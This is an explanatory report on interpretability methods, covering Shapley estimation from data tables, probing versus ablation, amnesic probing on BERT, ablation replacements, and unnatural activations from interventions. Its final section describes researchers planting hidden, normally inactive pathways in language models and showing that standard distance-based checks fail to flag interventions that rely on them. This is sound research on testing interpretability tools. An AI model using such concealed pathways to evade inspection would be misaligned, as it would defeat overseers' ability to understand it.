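Sometimes the person who wants an explanation can't run the model. A rejected applicant or a regulator may have only a table of past applicants and their scores. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) try to estimate Shapley values from such a table. They aim to be true to the data rather than to the model, because models with different Shapley values could have produced the same table.

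Their method learns from artificial examples:

1. Draw a random SCM and use it to generate a data set.
2. Train a small neural network to predict one of the variables from some of the others.
3. Compute the Shapley values of the network's predictions.
4. Train a larger network, ExplainerPFN, to predict these Shapley values from the inputs and predictions alone.

Once trained on many such examples, ExplainerPFN can estimate Shapley values for a new table without any access to the model behind it. In tests on real and synthetic data, it performed about as well as methods that also receive two to ten correct explanations from the model.

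"True to the data" means something somewhat different here than for conditional Shapley values. ExplainerPFN estimates the average explanation over all the models that could have produced the scores, weighted by how common such models were in its training. If X₁ and X₂ are always equal and the scores equal their common value, the model could be x₁, x₂ or (x₁ + x₂)/2. If training treated the two features alike, the average gives each half the credit. Conditional Shapley values do the same, but the two methods can differ in other cases, and ExplainerPFN's estimate also depends on which artificial models its developers chose for training.

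Lack of access to the model matters less when no feature is redundant and the model is simple. In the chain, regressing the scores on the features shows that f ignores X₁, but only someone who knows that f is linear can rely on this. Fonseca and Stoyanovich suggest that their method could help people check whether a proprietary model discriminates by race or gender. If another column in the table encodes the protected attribute exactly, no method that uses only the table can determine which of the two columns the model uses. Such a method can still show that the scores differ between groups, which is enough to check demographic parity.

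## The same distinction inside neural networks

People with full access to a neural network can also look at what happens between its inputs and its output. The network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces numbers, called activations, that later layers can use. Researchers can ask what information an activation contains or whether the rest of the network uses that information.

Researchers answer the first question with a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may still never use it, for instance because it is left over from earlier processing. Researchers answer the second question with an ablation, replacing an activation and measuring how the output changes.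 However, the replacement can put the network in an internal state that no real input produces.

### Two correlated activations

Let Z be a property of the input with a standard normal distribution, and let two activations carry it:

- H₁ = 2 + Z + U₁
- H₂ = 2 + Z + U₂

The noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1/4. The activations therefore each have mean 2 and variance 1.25, and their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The next layer uses only H₁, and the network's output is H₁.

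A linear probe on H₁ explains 80% of the variance of Z, and so does a probe on H₂. A probe on both gives each a weight of 4/9 and explains 89%. The results are the same for the two activations because probing doesn't depend on the next layer.

Ablation distinguishes H₁ from H₂. Replacing H₂ with any value leaves the output unchanged, while replacing H₁ with its value from another randomly chosen input produces a mean squared change in the output of 2 · 1.25 = 2.5.

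By analogy with feature attribution, the probe is true to the data and the ablation is true to the model. We can make the analogy exact by treating H₁ and H₂ as the features of the next layer. If both equal 3, the output is 1 above its average. The conditional Shapley values are 0.6 for H₁ and 0.4 for H₂, while the marginal ones are 1 and 0. A probe differs from a conditional Shapley value in that it usually predicts a property of the input rather than the network's output.

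### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, combined the two approaches to test whether a network uses a property that a probe can detect:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Repeat with new probes until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
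4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations, and compare the result with removing the same number of random directions.

In the example, one round is enough. The probe weights H₁ and H₂ equally, so step 2 removes their sum and leaves their difference. If we keep the means, H₁ becomes 2 + (H₁ − H₂)/2. The output changes by 1.125 in mean square, which is most of its variance of 1.25, so the network uses Z. If the next layer used H₁ − H₂ instead, the probe would be just as accurate, but removing Z would not change the output because Z cancels in the difference.

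Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Before any removal, it predicted about 94% of words correctly. (The words were visible to the model in this test.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 7% | 12% |
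| Part of speech, detailed | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% |

A probe can detect phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing would achieve, yet removing this information from the model's representation does not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. Coarse part of speech is the clearest case of information that the model still uses, because removing it hurts prediction, while removing random directions does almost no damage.

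The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, although Elazar and colleagues count them as important. The method removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing random ones was nearly as harmful. When they hid the words from the model, as in its training, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to 4.67%. By their own rule, this equal drop is no evidence that the model uses grammatical relations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that a removal has to be complete but also leave unrelated information intact.

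Probes can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them did not affect the answer.

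### What to put in an activation's place

The result of an ablation depends on the replacement. The table compares several replacements for H₁. The last column gives the share of cases in which H₁ and H₂ end up more than 2 apart, a gap that is rare on real inputs.

| Replacement for H₁ | Mean squared change in output | What it keeps of H₁'s distribution | More than 2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | everything | 0.5% |
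| Zero | 5.25 | nothing | 50% |
| Mean | 1.25 | the mean | 7% |
| Value from another input | 2.5 | everything except the correlation with H₂ | 21% |
| Optimized constant | 1.25 | the mean, in this case | 7% |
| Random draw given H₂ | 0.9 | everything, including the correlation with H₂ | 0.5% |

Zero does worst because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for an activation. The mean is more typical, but it is a constant, so it removes all the variation. A value from another input restores the variation but can conflict with H₂.

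Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the optimized constant, the value that keeps the network's output closest to the original on average over the inputs. They argue that an ablation can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect they want to measure, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Replacing the activation with one from another input does both. Suppose a network distinguishes two equally likely inputs using a single activation. Without that information, it should ideally give each answer a probability of 1/2, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If it receives the other input's activation instead, it becomes certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite.

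If the later computation is linear and the loss is squared error, the best constant is the mean, as in the table. Otherwise the best constant can be very different from the mean. Suppose an activation is always −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the next layer uses only its absolute value. Replacing the activation with its mean of 0, a value it never takes, changes the output from 1 to 0. Replacing it with 1 leaves the output unchanged, which is correct because the activation's variation doesn't affect the output.

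Li and Janson tested the replacements on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that mention two people and end just before one of their names. They ablated each of 156 components separately. For the median component, the loss from using the optimized constant was 11% of the loss from using zero, 33% of the loss from using the mean and 18% of the loss from using the component's value on another input.

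These percentages show how much the choice of replacement matters, but not that the optimized constant is the right choice. By definition, that constant has the lowest loss among replacements that contain no information about the input. The definition also allows it to be a value that the component never takes. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may activate mechanisms the network does not normally use for the task.

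Another option is to take the replacement from a closely matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses such replacements because each component then takes a value it would have for a real input. It compares ways of finding a circuit, the part of a network that performs a given task. For one method on GPT-2 small, circuits found with matched inputs had an error of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for the mean and 0.30 for an optimized constant. But Mueller and colleagues also evaluated the circuits with matched inputs, which they acknowledge favors circuits found the same way. On a model they trained to contain a known circuit, the same method did slightly worse with matched inputs, scoring 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the mean and 0.77 for an optimized constant.

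No replacement solves the problem of redundancy. Some components of GPT-2 small are backups that take over when others fail, so ablating a backup alone has little effect. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find these backups by ablating one component at a time, the scores ranged from 0.60 with zero as the replacement to 0.75 with the mean, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's own method, which accounts for other ablated components, scored at least 0.94 with every replacement tested.

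### Where the parallel with input features breaks down

Li and Janson themselves draw the parallel with feature attribution, noting that researchers studying input features introduced many of these replacements first. They cite Janzing and colleagues and Datta and colleagues among those who replace a feature with random values from its own distribution. They also describe the familiar objection that such values create unrealistic inputs, and the usual remedy of drawing from the conditional distribution.

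They argue that this remedy helps little inside a network, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. A conditional draw would then hardly change the neuron, and almost any replacement that did change it would create an unnatural state. In the example, lowering the variance of each noise term from 0.25 to 0.01 would shrink the effect of the conditional draw from 0.9 to 0.04, even though the next layer would still use only H₁. The same conflict arises when two input features are always equal. Li and Janson therefore try only to avoid replacements that give the later layers misleading information, and accept unnatural states.

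### Internal states that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions can easily produce unnatural activations, even when each coordinate takes a value that occurs naturally. Combining some coordinates of one natural activation vector with the remaining coordinates of another is guaranteed to give a natural vector only if every combination of the coordinates' individual values occurs naturally. If the natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, for example, combining (1, 0) with (0, 1) can give (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also measured three common kinds of intervention in large language models, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

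This is often harmless. Replacing H₂ in the example creates unnatural pairs, but the next layer does not use H₂. An intervention is misleading when it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units that predicts class A if the sum of their outputs is positive. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and natural inputs from class B activate none. Adding the difference between the two class averages to a class B activation changes the prediction to A. But for one of the two class B inputs, the change comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive on all natural inputs, so it does not show how the network normally recognizes class A. Averages can also be unrepresentative. The average of the two class A activations has a sum of zero, so the network would not assign it to class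 A.

The analogy to shuffled input features is this report's own. Grant and colleagues instead compare their work with research on counterfactual explanations. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) does mention in one sentence that methods that explain a model by altering its inputs have a related problem.

Several methods try to keep altered activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the natural distribution when they search for the directions to alter. In a large language model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less successful. In a synthetic task, searching with only a modified version of the penalty gave a distance of 0.007 between the natural and altered distributions, compared with 0.032 when they used only the usual goal of producing the intended output.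 Both kinds of intervention succeeded more than 99% of the time. Other methods change activations gradually to steer a model's output. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that moving activations in a straight line gave predictions that did not match the intended distribution, while following the curved surface on which natural activations lie worked much better. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a generative model of a network's activations to keep altered activations close to natural ones. Like conditional sampling of input features, these methods depend on how accurately they model the natural distribution.

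### Planted pathways

But staying close to natural activations doesn't guarantee the right explanation. Liu and Chen tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then altered activations to change a model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". By switching the pathways off, they could check whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

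On this pronoun task, two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying which successful interventions depended on a hidden pathway, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. These misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the valid ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while the model's usual mechanism often requires a larger change.

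They propose looking at the later layers instead. Their test restricts each later unit to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their natural ranges. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Checking each unit separately misses unnatural combinations, just as checking each input feature's range would.

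Liu and Chen also applied the test to the original models, without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on units outside their natural ranges. This is reassuring only about failures that push units out of range, because the test had detected 80% to 94% of the misleading successes when planted pathways did so, but at most 2.6% when they did not. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to contain the real signal and searched for others that could change a verb between singular and plural, about 30% of the successes depended on units outside their natural ranges. Without a planted pathway to switch off, they could not confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism.
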